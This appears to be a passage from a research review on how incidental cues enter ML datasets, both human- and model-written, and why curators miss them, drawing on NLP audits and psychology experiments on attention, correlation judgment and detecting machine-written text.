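They then tested models on examples by writers who were absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of new writers than on a random split of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether the new writers had simply written harder questions, they moved 10% to 30% of one writer's examples into the training set and removed the same number of others. This should have made little difference if the questions were only harder. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for the most productive writers in both question-answering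 datasets. It hardly changed on MultiNLI, perhaps because that corpus is much larger and less dependent on a few people.

Writers may also pick up habits from their instructions, as Gururangan and colleagues suspected of SNLI's worked example. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) took the worked examples from the instructions for 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. For each dataset, they picked out the most common wording in those examples and counted it in the finished data. On average, the wording occurred in 73% of the worked examples and about 60% of the examples workers wrote. All three worked examples for the event-duration questions in MC-TACO, a dataset about time, contained "how long", and so did 88% of the event-duration questions workers wrote. In Quoref, a reading test, 36% of the worked examples asked for the name of a person or thing,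 as did almost 60% of the questions workers wrote.

Some of this resemblance is expected, because some of the wordings are as general as "what" followed by an auxiliary verb, and "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. The team therefore asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without worked examples. "How long" appeared in 38% of the duration questions written without examples and 68% of those written with them. For Quoref's task, the share of questions about names rose from 8% to 32%. The test was very small, and students are not paid crowd workers, but it compares the same task under two sets of instructions, which an audit of finished data can't do.

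These repeated wordings don't necessarily give away an answer, since "how long" fits any length of time. They mainly do harm by narrowing what the model learns. Parmar and colleagues trained a language model only on questions that used the common wordings. Averaged over seven datasets, it scored 55.9 on test questions with those wordings and 42.2 on the rest. With the full training data, the scores were 56.4 and 52.4.

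Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, investigated whether cues come from the writers' mental shortcuts. They had 73 workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages and recorded the time and keystrokes for each question. They also measured habits that might save effort, such as writing the right answer first, copying phrases from the passage, or reusing the same wording. Then 49 of the workers took cognitive reflection tests, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer that people can reject with a little thought. Several of the habits correlated moderately with the test scores.

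Models that saw only part of the input, or that matched words between the passage and the options, did better on questions from the workers who showed these habits most strongly. Neither passage length nor the number of questions a worker had already written predicted the habits, so the study does not support the idea that difficult passages or fatigue caused them.

The link between habits and easy questions was much weaker for single questions than for each worker's average. A checker can recognize a habit, such as putting the right answer first, only by comparing many questions by the same worker, and would seldom be able to do that if the questions arrived in random order.

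### Attempts to prevent or remove the cues

Paullada and colleagues attribute many cues to assumptions in task design and to vague instructions, and conclude that curators can address them by rethinking how they collect data. But cues can also appear when the instructions are explicit. Malaviya and colleagues told their workers to write challenging questions that nobody could answer from the question alone or the passage alone. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A model without the passage was right 42% of the time, and a model without the question 59%. General knowledge probably explains some of the 42%, since a well-read person could also answer some questions about history or science without a passage. It less easily explains the 59%, because that model wasn't given the question it had to answer.

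MultiNLI's makers drew premises from a wider range of sources, and its labels are harder to predict from the hypotheses alone than SNLI's. But workers still had to write one sentence for each of the three labels, and the quickest ways to do that stayed the same. The story dataset's makers controlled for authorship but missed a cue that came from the writing task. Both groups changed other parts of the process but kept the task that led workers to write in predictable ways.

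Gururangan and colleagues considered cleaning the data by deleting every example that their hypothesis-only classifier got right, but deletion can create new patterns. If a curator deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in examples with the other two labels and becomes a cue for those instead. Deletion also removes examples that teach useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal.

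Mirroring worked for the argument dataset because its makers had written every wrong warrant to support the opposite claim. Few datasets have that property. Even in this one, mirroring balanced only the warrants. Niven and Kao found that a model trained and tested on mirrored data could score above chance by learning which words in the claim tended to go with which words in the warrant. This is a practical case of the limit on balancing that Schwartz and Stanovsky described in theory. Niven and Kao avoided the problem by training on the original items and testing on the mirrored ones.

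### Text written by language models

Many curators now get their examples from a language model. A model has no need to save effort, but its examples still contain cues, which can be stronger than those in human-written examples. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, an earlier account of the SNLI remake described above, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) trained the same kind of hypothesis-only classifier on human-written and model-written versions of the data. It was right 72% of the time on the human version, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama 2's and 96% on GPT-4's.

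A classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses classified 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly, compared with 72% of new human ones. GPT-4 apparently had much the same writing habits as people and followed them more consistently. For a caption about two women hiking, one person wrote a false sentence that put them in a living room, while GPT-4 put them in a swimming pool, a setting it also used for thousands of other people.

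Proebsting and Poliak used models from 2023 and did not filter the output or ask for variety. The figures therefore apply to curators who replace workers with a model and change nothing else.

Machine-written text also has stylistic patterns that reveal its source. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues gave the same prompts to five leading chatbots of 2024 and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

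Vocabulary is part of what identifies the source of an answer. Accuracy hardly fell when the team shuffled the words in each answer, which destroys grammar and argument but keeps the word counts. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the answers, which suggests that vocabulary isn't the only clue. In a similar test on four smaller models, telling them to write a single short paragraph lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and telling them to avoid lists, bold text and other formatting lowered it to 91.4%. Standardising the layout of the answers therefore removes only a small part of what identifies their source.

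If a curator of preference data takes most of the better answers from one model and most of the worse ones from another, a tell can become an incidental cue. A model that scores answers could then learn to recognise the first model's style, while the curator would see only sensible choices. Sun and colleagues also found that a model trained on another model's text can pick up its tells, so tells may spread from one dataset to the next.

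### Conversations that reveal their dataset

Data from real users might seem safer, since nobody told the users what to write. Suh and Chang (2026) tested seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*. Some of the people were using a free chatbot, some were comparing models on a public website, some had chosen to share their chats, and some were paid workers following instructions.

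Suh and Chang first removed duplicates and obvious marks of origin, such as the tags that one collection uses in place of names. They also replaced every chatbot reply with the same placeholder, leaving only the users' messages. A classifier then identified the right collection 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. It recognised 86% of the conversations by paid workers. It did worst on a larger release of one of the other collections, which it often confused with the original release.

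In an easier test with three collections, the classifier was right 72.5% of the time, and 68.8% of the time when given only the user's first message. Using just the number of messages and words gave 38.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so how much users write doesn't by itself explain the result.

Curators usually compare such collections by category, such as the share of conversations about health or programming. To find out whether categories explained the result, Suh and Chang had a language model label each conversation by its topic, the user's purpose, and how later messages followed earlier ones. For each pair of collections, they selected subsets with the same proportion of every category and the same distribution of lengths. New classifiers trained on the matched subsets were still right 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Matching lowered accuracy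 by only three to six percentage points.

In the reverse test, by contrast, when the team selected subsets with the same classifier scores, most of the differences in category disappeared too. The classifier had therefore picked up most of what the categories describe, along with differences they miss. A curator could find two collections alike in topic and purpose, yet a model could still easily tell them apart using differences that people find much harder to detect.

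The origin of a conversation becomes an incidental cue only when the desired response differs by source, as in the chunks of post-training data that Murray and colleagues describe.

### From a cue in the data to a model that uses it

All these audits measure what a model could exploit, so researchers have to test a trained model to show that it does. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into the examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences correctly classified 93.4% of the first group and 72.7% of the second. This suggests that the model relied on the same cues as the classifier, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording.

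Liu and colleagues made a narrower comparison between test examples whose telltale phrases all pointed to the right label and examples whose phrases all pointed to a wrong one. InferSent, an older model, scored 97.2% on the first kind and 58.9% on the second. RoBERTa, the strongest of the six models they tested, scored 98.9% and 75.8%. Better models were less easily misled, but even RoBERTa scored 23 points lower on the second kind.

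They also changed the training data. They removed every example from SNLI's training set that contained a phrase that appeared with one label more than 80% of the time, which left about two thirds of the set. They also trained the same model on an equally large set from which they had removed examples at random. For one model, removing the examples with these phrases reduced the gap between the two kinds of test example from 29.4 points to 21.3. This is better evidence that the phrases had influenced the model, because only the choice of training examples differed. However, most of the reduction came from lower accuracy on examples where the phrases had helped. Accuracy on the misleading examples rose by only three points, from 67.9% to 70.9%.

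The mirrored arguments give the clearest result of this kind. BERT's accuracy fell to chance once the warrants alone no longer revealed the answer, even though its input still included the claim, the reason and the warrants.

### Who found the cues, and when

The table gives each dataset's release year and the year the cue was first reported in the research literature.

| Dataset | Released | Cue reported | Method that exposed it | Who found it |
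|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2015 | 2018 | Classifier given only the hypothesis | Outsiders, and a team that included one of the makers |
| Visual question answering | 2015 | 2016 | Analysis of trained models' answers | A team that included some of the makers |
| Story cloze | 2016 | 2017 | Classifier given only the endings | Outsiders |
| MultiNLI | 2017 | 2018 | Classifier given only the hypothesis | Outsiders, and a team that included one of the makers |
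| Argument reasoning | 2017 | 2018 for cue words, 2019 for their full effect | Study of items that models found easy, then a model given only the warrants | The makers, then outsiders |
| OpenBookQA | 2018 | 2019 | Model that identifies the writer, then tests on new writers | Outsiders |
| Quoref | 2019 | 2022 | Comparison of the data with its instructions | Outsiders |
| TruthfulQA | 2021 | 2025 | Simple rules applied to the answer options | Outsiders |

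The delays range from about one to four years. In half of these cases the dataset's makers helped find the cue, so they could see it as well as outsiders could. The auditors also did not have to wait for new technology. The story audit used logistic regression, a method decades older than the dataset, and a student project found SNLI's cue before the 2018 papers appeared.

These dates are an imperfect measure of how long a cue stays hidden. They record when somebody published the cue, which may be long after its discovery. The table also leaves out datasets whose cues nobody has reported yet, and for those the delay is still growing. It can't show how common such cues are, since auditors tend to choose popular datasets and journal editors have little interest in an audit that finds nothing.

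The dates also give little evidence of why the makers missed the cue, and their papers only partly explain it. SNLI's makers reported no test on hypotheses alone, but the makers of the story dataset looked for cues with nine methods and found none.

The argument dataset's makers had run almost the right test two years before Niven and Kao. They added mirrored versions of the items to the training set, and their models fell to the level of guessing. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, they took this as evidence that the task was hard and "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". Niven and Kao's results suggest instead that mirroring had removed the word cues that models could use.

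Readers can find a mistake like this in a paper only if the dataset's makers wrote down both the result and their reasoning. Makers seldom report what they noticed while reading the examples, so an auditor usually can't tell whether they overlooked a pattern or saw it and thought it harmless.

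## Psychology experiments on attention and on judging correlations

Laboratory experiments can separate patterns that people overlook from patterns that they notice and dismiss, because the experimenter controls what people are shown and can question them afterwards. The relevant experiments tested students, doctors and people recruited online, but none tested people who build datasets. The closest participants were 171 computer science students who interpreted a plot. Dataset builders also have plenty of time, software that can count, and colleagues who can take a second look, advantages that most of these participants lacked.

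### Missing what is in plain view

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules (small abnormal growths). The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, as did all 25 participants without medical training. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed it had looked directly at it (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Inattentional blindness in medicine*).

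*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested radiologists with unexpected abnormalities that, unlike a gorilla, matter to a patient's health. Fifty radiologists searched scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two thirds of them did not report the mass. In a follow-up, 30 radiologists received a list of abnormalities that might appear, and only 3% missed the mass. Experience did not predict who missed it.

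Reading a sample of a text dataset is more like reading medical reports than searching scans. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For 44 of the doctors, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* warning the reader not to blink, and 33 marked or mentioned it. For the other 46, it was a normal finding from an eye examination, placed between two remarks about bones, and only 10 marked or mentioned it.

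Incidental cues are more like the eye examination than the television quotation. A sentence about someone sleeping is ordinary English and doesn't look wrong in a set of caption pairs. But the doctors had only one chance to notice one sentence, while a curator may see the same phrase fifteen times. Some doctors may also have noticed the sentence and not thought it worth writing down, since nobody asked about it directly.

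People can still miss patterns in plotted data if they look at the plot for only one purpose. In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021) showed online participants a quick series of scatterplots and asked which way the blue crosses sloped more often. In two of the plots, the green circles formed a dinosaur. They showed other participants the same plots at the same speed, but told them only to watch for anything unusual.

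| What people could miss | Missed by people with a narrow task | Missed by people told to look more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Breast mass in a lung scan | 66% of 50 | 3% of 30 |
| Swollen lymph nodes in the same scan | 30% of 50 | 10% of 30 |
| Dinosaur in plots shown for 1 second | 93% of 15 | 25% of 20 |
| Dinosaur in plots shown for 2.5 seconds | 61% of 18 | 11% of 19 |

The figures for the wider task somewhat overstate how many people noticed the dinosaur, because several who reported it also reported a gorilla that wasn't there. The differences are still large, and they support the explanation that people can have a pattern in view without noticing it. Someone who checks whether each label is correct has a narrow task, much like the people judging the slope of the crosses.

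A wider instruction may not help curators as much. People recognise a dinosaur when they see one, and radiologists know what a breast mass looks like, but a slight excess of "not" among the contradictions isn't recognisable in the same way. A curator told to look for anything unusual might still miss it.

Expertise sometimes helps people notice the unexpected, but Hults and colleagues call the evidence mixed. In one survey, only 34 of 699 anaesthesia doctors reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, and experience made little difference. But in a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. The experienced officers may have done better because they knew that guns turn up in cars. Hults and colleagues suggest that training helps by making people expect things they otherwise wouldn't, and that a second reviewer with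 a different goal may catch what the first one misses. A dataset team could easily arrange this by having one reader check the labels and another check the wording.

"Blindness" is also an overstatement, because people can take in some information about an object they say they didn't notice. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), people briefly saw a cross and judged which of its arms was longer. On the last trial, a red line appeared to one side. Of the people who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 64% correctly chose which side the line had been on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In later experiments in the series, people tended to answer "no" when they were unsure. A curator who reports nothing odd may therefore have taken in something that a more specific question would bring out, although the effect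 was small and appeared only when results were averaged across many people.

### A gorilla in the data

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested whether having a specific question makes people explore data less. They invented a dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. One group of students had to test three hypotheses, for example that women who walked more had a lower index, and also had to say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving. Fourteen of the 19 students with hypotheses missed it, as did 5 of the 14 without.

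Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) objected in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis, since any choice of what to measure or plot depends on some idea of what matters. They also compared the experiment to a magician's misdirection, in which researchers hide something, distract people with a task, and then reveal what they missed, though any dataset contains countless things that nobody notices. They also argued that a gorilla is a poor stand-in for a discovery, because it is irrelevant to a study of health and everyone would recognize one immediately.

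In their reply, *The data-hypothesis conversation* (Yanai and Lercher, 2021), the experimenters defined a hypothesis as an idea someone sets out to test and argued that the critics had broadened the word to cover all thought. They had used the hypotheses as a distraction to test whether hypotheses distract. They used the gorilla only to tell whether a student had plotted the data.

The reply to the misdirection objection is convincing, at least for curators, because checking labels is a real task that takes up attention in the same way. But the reply also changes what the result is evidence for. Students with hypotheses often never drew the plot, so they had no gorilla in view, and their result is better explained by people not looking than by people looking and failing to notice. The critics' remark about recognition remains a problem for curators. Anyone can recognize a gorilla in a scatterplot,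 but a curator has to suspect that a hypothesis alone might give away its label before thinking of hiding the premise.

The result is uncertain. Two statisticians reanalysed it in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* and found the data about six times as likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla as they would be if it had no effect. For someone who began with even odds, that leaves a 14% chance of no effect. The size of the effect is even less certain and could be anything from tiny to huge.

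### Judging correlations without counting

Noticing an incidental cue requires detecting a correlation between some feature and the label. Jennings, Amabile and Ross (1982), in *Informal covariation assessment*, measured how well people do this without calculating. In one task, people briefly studied ten pairs of numbers, then judged whether the relation between the paired numbers was positive or negative and how strong it was. The true correlation ranged from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). People did not reliably detect a relation until the correlation reached roughly 0.6 or 0.7, and they rated even strong relations as fairly weak.

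Few cues in a dataset correlate that strongly with a label. For example, a word might occur in a tenth of the examples, and 65% of those might have the same one of three equally common labels. A careful count of 200 examples could detect this pattern, but the word's correlation with the label is only about 0.22. Even if every example containing the word had that label, the correlation would be only about 0.47, because most examples with the label don't contain the word. The comparison is rough, because the participants judged pairs of numbers, and a word that never appears under the wrong label may stand out more than its correlation suggests. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that reading a few hundred more examples would reveal most cues, and it supports the explanation that people fail to notice patterns in the examples they read.

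People miss patterns partly because they don't weigh all the evidence equally. To judge whether "outdoors" goes with entailment, a reader needs four counts: entailments with and without the word, and other examples with and without it. Experiments have repeatedly found that people give the most weight to cases where both things are present and the least to cases where both are absent. A reader who remembers thirty entailments with "outdoors" may suspect a cue even if the word is just as common under the other labels. A reader may also miss a cue that is mostly about what is absent, such as contradictions that rarely mention a reason.

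People also see correlations that aren't there. Chapman and Chapman (1967) studied a test in which psychiatric patients draw a person and a clinician interprets the drawing. Clinicians believed, for example, that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes. The Chapmans gave undergraduates drawings, each paired with a patient's supposed symptoms, and made sure the two were unrelated across the set. The students reported the same associations as the clinicians, and a 1969 study with inkblots repeated the finding, as *Illusory Correlation* (2021) recounts.

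King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, traced such illusions partly to the meanings of words. People with no training in handwriting analysis looked at handwriting samples paired with invented personality profiles. In one experiment the pairing was random. In another, a handwriting feature and a trait were almost perfectly correlated, in either the expected direction or the opposite one. Ordinary associations between words, such as "bold" for handwriting and "confident" for a person, biased people's judgments of how handwriting features and traits were related.

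Expectations can also affect which of two real patterns a person reports. Yanai and Lercher, in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, asked 171 computer science students what relation they expected between wealth and happiness, then showed them a plot of invented data. Richer people were happier within each age group but less happy when all ages were combined. Of the students who had expected a positive relation, 35% said the data suggested that wealth leads to happiness, compared with 13% of those who had expected a negative one. The plot partly supported both answers, so the students who disagreed were not simply making mistakes.

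A curator expects to find the relation the dataset is supposed to teach. These experiments suggest that the curator will easily see that relation in the examples, whether or not a model will use it, and will be slower to see one that no theory predicts. The findings apply mainly to curators who rely on reading, because a program that counts words by label isn't influenced by expectations.

### Knowing what an example is meant to teach

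A curator who notices a feature can still miss the unintended pattern if they can't imagine how the examples look to a learner who doesn't know what they're for. People who know something find it hard to predict the judgments of people who don't, a related difficulty that economists call the *curse of knowledge*.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, first asked 51 business students to predict eight companies' profits per share for 1980 from reports that ended in 1979. They then showed other students the same reports with the actual 1980 figures filled in, and paid them for accurately guessing what the first group had predicted, on average. A perfect guesser would ignore the actual figure. The economists measured how far people fell short of this with a number w:

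guess = w × actual figure + (1 − w) × first group's prediction

To take an invented example, if the first group predicted $3.00 and the actual figure was $4.00, a guess of $3.40 gives w = 0.4. People with no bias would have w = 0, and people who assumed that everyone knew the answer would have w = 1.

The guesses generally fell somewhere in between. A footnote about one company, Diamond Shamrock, suggests how this happens. The company's report mentioned in passing that an acquisition had temporarily cut profits by about 30 cents a share. To someone who knows that profits then rose by about 30 cents, the remark seems to give away the answer, but other readers have no reason to single it out. Similarly, a curator who already knows the lesson of an example may find the relevant part obvious and see everything else as background.

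Telling people the right answer after each guess did not reduce the bias. When groups of nine students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's prediction, the bias in their guesses fell by about half, though the reduction was statistically clear for only three of the eight companies. Dataset teams don't trade assets, and colleagues who all know what a dataset is for may share the same bias. Two further groups, who had not seen the actual figures, guessed the first group's predictions without any consistent bias. This finding is more useful to dataset teams because it suggests showing the examples to someone who doesn't know what they are meant to teach.

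For her 1990 doctoral research at Stanford University, Elizabeth Newton had people tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table while listeners tried to name the songs. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of them, but the listeners named only 3 out of 120. Tappers hear the tune in their heads as they tap, and find it hard to imagine hearing the taps alone.

Both studies support the explanation that people notice a feature but don't foresee its effect. A curator who knows that a list of outdated bird names is meant to teach about birds may find it harder to imagine what else the list could teach. The parallel is limited, because Newton's tappers and the business students had to predict other people, whose minds work much like their own. A model may pick up features that no person would use, so a curator who put aside everything they knew could still predict its behaviour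 badly.

### Learning a pattern without being able to state it

Curators who spend weeks with a dataset might absorb its patterns without being able to describe them. The main evidence for this kind of learning comes from experiments with artificial grammars, which the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced in the 1960s. These are sets of rules about which letter may follow which. People memorise strings that obey the rules, such as "vtvtm" and "xmmxrvm", without knowing that there are any rules. The experimenter then tells them that rules exist and asks them to judge which new strings obey them. They typically get about 65% right, where guessing would give 50%, but they can say very little about the rules.

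Reber concluded that people learn abstract rules unconsciously. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, proposed instead that people remember which pairs of letters appeared in the strings and can reject a new string that contains an unfamiliar pair. People's conscious knowledge of letter pairs, measured by a recognition test, was enough to account for how well they judged whole strings. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* points out that the permitted pairs and triples capture most of the structure of such grammars, which makes it hard to tell memory for fragments from knowledge of rules.

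Other researchers have looked for unconscious knowledge by asking people how confident they are in their answers. In an experiment quoted in *Unconscious knowledge*, ten people scored 65% on the answers they described as pure guesses. *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* used rules that link letters far apart in a string, which people can't learn just by remembering pairs of neighboring letters. When people tried to pick the string that broke the rules, they still tended to pick the one that followed them, as though they couldn't control a feeling of familiarity. There is therefore reasonable evidence of some unconscious knowledge, but most results from the simpler grammars can be explained without it.

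Both sides of the dispute accept that people can learn regularities they don't report, and this matters more to a curator than what they disagree about. A reader who seems not to have noticed a pattern in plain view may have learned it well enough to guess with but not well enough to mention. A team could therefore learn more by testing experienced readers than by asking them whether they saw any patterns. It could hide part of each example, ask them to guess the label, and check whether they do better than chance. But people in these experiments deliberately memorised a small set of short strings. Someone who reads thousands of long examples once, while thinking about something else, may learn much less.

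### Failing to imitate chance

People are also bad at being random, which makes it hard for them to write varied examples. When asked to invent a series of coin tosses, they switch between heads and tails too often and avoid long runs. In 200 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of at least one run of six or more is above 95%, but few people would include one in an invented series. Producing random sequences also takes effort, so *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation* used the task to occupy people's attention while they learned something else.

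This habit explains where some patterns come from more than why people miss them. Suppose a curator writes prompts that each contain ten true-or-false questions and varies the answers by feel, so that each answer differs from the previous one 60% of the time. After the first question in each prompt, a model could then be right 60% of the time by reversing the previous answer. Each of the curator's answers is still correct, and there may be equal numbers of true and false answers.

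The habit may also make such patterns harder to spot. People tend to judge sequences that alternate too often as more random than truly random ones, so a colleague who checks the answers by eye could easily approve them. Curators can use a program to put the answers in random order, which people in a laboratory usually can't do. This works only for choices that someone has thought to randomise, and a writer's choice of words, excuses and settings is much harder to randomise than the order of answers.

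## Tests of whether people can see what a dataset teaches

Some studies resemble a curator's work more than the psychology experiments do. They gave real datasets to machine learning researchers, or machine-written articles to people who use chatbots for work, and compared both groups' answers with a program's.

These studies measured three different abilities: identifying which dataset or writer an example came from, naming the feature that reveals the source or label, and predicting how a model will behave after training on the data. A reader can have one ability without the others, for example by sorting texts correctly on a feeling they can't explain. A curator usually has to name a pattern to remove it, and has to predict its effect to decide whether it is worth removing.

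### Sorting images by dataset

In 2011, Torralba and Efros proposed a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a player sees an image and says which of several datasets it came from. Researchers now call this task *dataset classification*. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated it with three huge collections whose makers wanted variety. One holds photographs from the sharing site Flickr, another captioned images from around the internet, and a third, DataComp, captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

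Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning each sorted 100 images. They had no time limit and could browse as many labelled examples as they liked while deciding. On average they were right 45.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 84.7% for a neural network. Only two scored above 50%. The 14 who had done research in computer vision did no better than the others.

Over 2,000 judgments, 45.4% is too far above 33.3% to be luck, so the volunteers had picked up something. When asked what they had used, three mentioned DataComp's white backgrounds, which Liu and He accept as a useful cue. Six mentioned people as a sign of the Flickr collection, but all three collections contain people. Volunteers also named cartoons, products and logos as signs of each of the other two collections. They may have been wrong about what helped them.

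The vision researchers were better at predicting the network's score than at doing the task. Before they knew the result, nine of them estimated how accurate a network would be. Six said 80%, two said 60% and one said 90%. Most therefore expected a network to find much more in the images than they could themselves. A curator who knows this has a good reason to train a classifier as a check, even without knowing what it will pick up.

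The network had a large advantage because it trained on a million images from each collection. It did much worse with fewer images, unless it trained on altered copies of them, such as random crops or blends of two pictures, a technique called *augmentation*.

| Training images from each collection | Accuracy without augmentation | Accuracy with full augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 43.2% | 72.4% |
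| 100,000 | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 76.8% | 84.7% |

With 10,000 images per collection and no augmentation, the network did slightly worse than the volunteers, who had probably looked at far fewer images. People may therefore have learned more from each image. But with augmentation, which adds no new photographs, the network reached 72.4%, so the same images contained enough information for that score. The comparison between people who have seen few images and a network trained on many is unequal, but it is also the one that matters to curators in practice.

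When the researchers shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a new network, it still scored 68.4%, so the original network did not depend on traces too fine for people to see, such as those left by image compression. As a check, they trained another network to tell apart three random samples from a single collection. On new images it did no better than guessing, as expected if the samples had no real differences.

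### Web text and generated images

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) reports a smaller test with text from C4 and FineWeb, two datasets for training language models. Both come from Common Crawl, and their makers filtered it in similar ways. Two machine learning researchers looked at several texts from each dataset and then sorted 100 new ones. Their average accuracy was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. A small language model trained as a classifier scored 88%.

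Two people made only 200 judgments, so the 63% could be off by about seven points either way. The classifier had also seen far more text, about 160 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from each dataset. The result agrees with the image study, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

The team then changed the texts to find out which features the classifier was using. When they stripped out line breaks, list markers and other layout, a new classifier's accuracy fell to 72%. When they had a language model rewrite every text, accuracy fell only to 83% or 80%, depending on how closely the rewrite followed the original. It fell to 66% when they also told the model to avoid formatting. Layout therefore accounted for much of the difference between the datasets, though no single feature accounted for all of it.

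Anyone can see a line break, but to use line breaks as a cue, a reader has to suspect that one dataset has more of them and keep track across many texts. Mansour and Heckel describe a third dataset, DCLM-Baseline, in which the cue is easy to use because the program that extracted the text very often put blank lines between sentences.

Classifiers don't always do better than people. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well each could tell apart pictures from different image generators. On two generators with different designs but similar picture quality, people were close to guessing, while three classifiers scored between 86% and 99.7%. On the smallest and largest versions of a single generator, the classifiers scored only 57% to 75%, and people did about as well.

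This is probably because the larger version makes better pictures, and people know how to judge a picture's quality. The classifiers seem to have relied on something else. One of them could tell a generator's pictures from real photographs 99.8% of the time using only a patch 16 pixels wide from the centre. Texture at that scale is plausibly a feature that classifiers detect more easily than people do.

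All three studies measured how well people tell sources apart, and Liu and He also asked people to name cues. None of the studies tested whether people could predict an effect.

### Readers who work with chatbots

Some people are very good at telling machine-written text from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave readers English non-fiction articles of up to about 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. For each of these, a language model had written another article with the same title and subtitle.

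Russell and colleagues first had five people label 60 articles as human-written or machine-written. Four of them rarely or never used chatbots for writing, and they did little better than guessing. They labelled 57% of the machine-written articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited chatbot text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then found four more people with similar backgrounds to the fifth, and all of them did well too. These five experts, including the original one, caught 93% of the machine-written articles on average and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

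The experts then read 240 more articles. Some came from models that most of the experts hadn't used, and some from a model told to avoid the giveaways they had listed. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five experts was wrong only once, even though nobody had told them which of their answers were right. Only one of the automatic detectors in the study did as well.

This is strong evidence that some people can do the task, but weaker evidence that using chatbots gave them the skill. The team looked for people who resembled its best performer, and people who write and edit a lot may notice more in any text. Nine readers are too few to tell whether the skill came from using chatbots or from writing and editing.

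The readers also wrote a paragraph explaining each decision, so the study measured whether they could name the cue. About half of the experts' explanations mentioned vocabulary, including words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". About a third mentioned sentence structure, such as listing exactly three items. The other readers often mistook any unusual word or neutral tone for a sign of a machine, and expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than a model, when people actually make more.

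The five experts were very good at telling sources apart, but only one mentioned the names Emily and Sarah, which were among the strongest cues. At least one of these names appeared in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is frequent enough to see in a set of 30 articles, so sample size can't explain why the other four didn't mention them. They may have noticed the names and not written them down, or stopped looking once they had enough other clues.

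The experts' clues could also go out of date. One expert caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when o1-pro had instructions to avoid detection. This expert had come to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Another expert, who relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, caught 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same round.

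A curator who has worked with a chatbot for years has read a lot of its writing. That experience should help them notice stylistic tells that recur in everything the chatbot writes, but it is less likely to help them notice a pattern that exists only in one new dataset.

### Practice with and without feedback

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested practice more directly by randomly assigning 254 Czech speakers to two groups. Each person saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, one passage came from a human author's text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. One group learned the right answer after every pair, and the other only at the end.

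The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1% of the time and improved over time, while the other group was right 55.4% of the time and did not improve. Members of the second group made the most mistakes when they were most confident, and did worse than chance at the top of the confidence scale. A few were wrong so consistently that they had probably settled on a false rule. One common mistake was to assume that the more readable passage came from a person.

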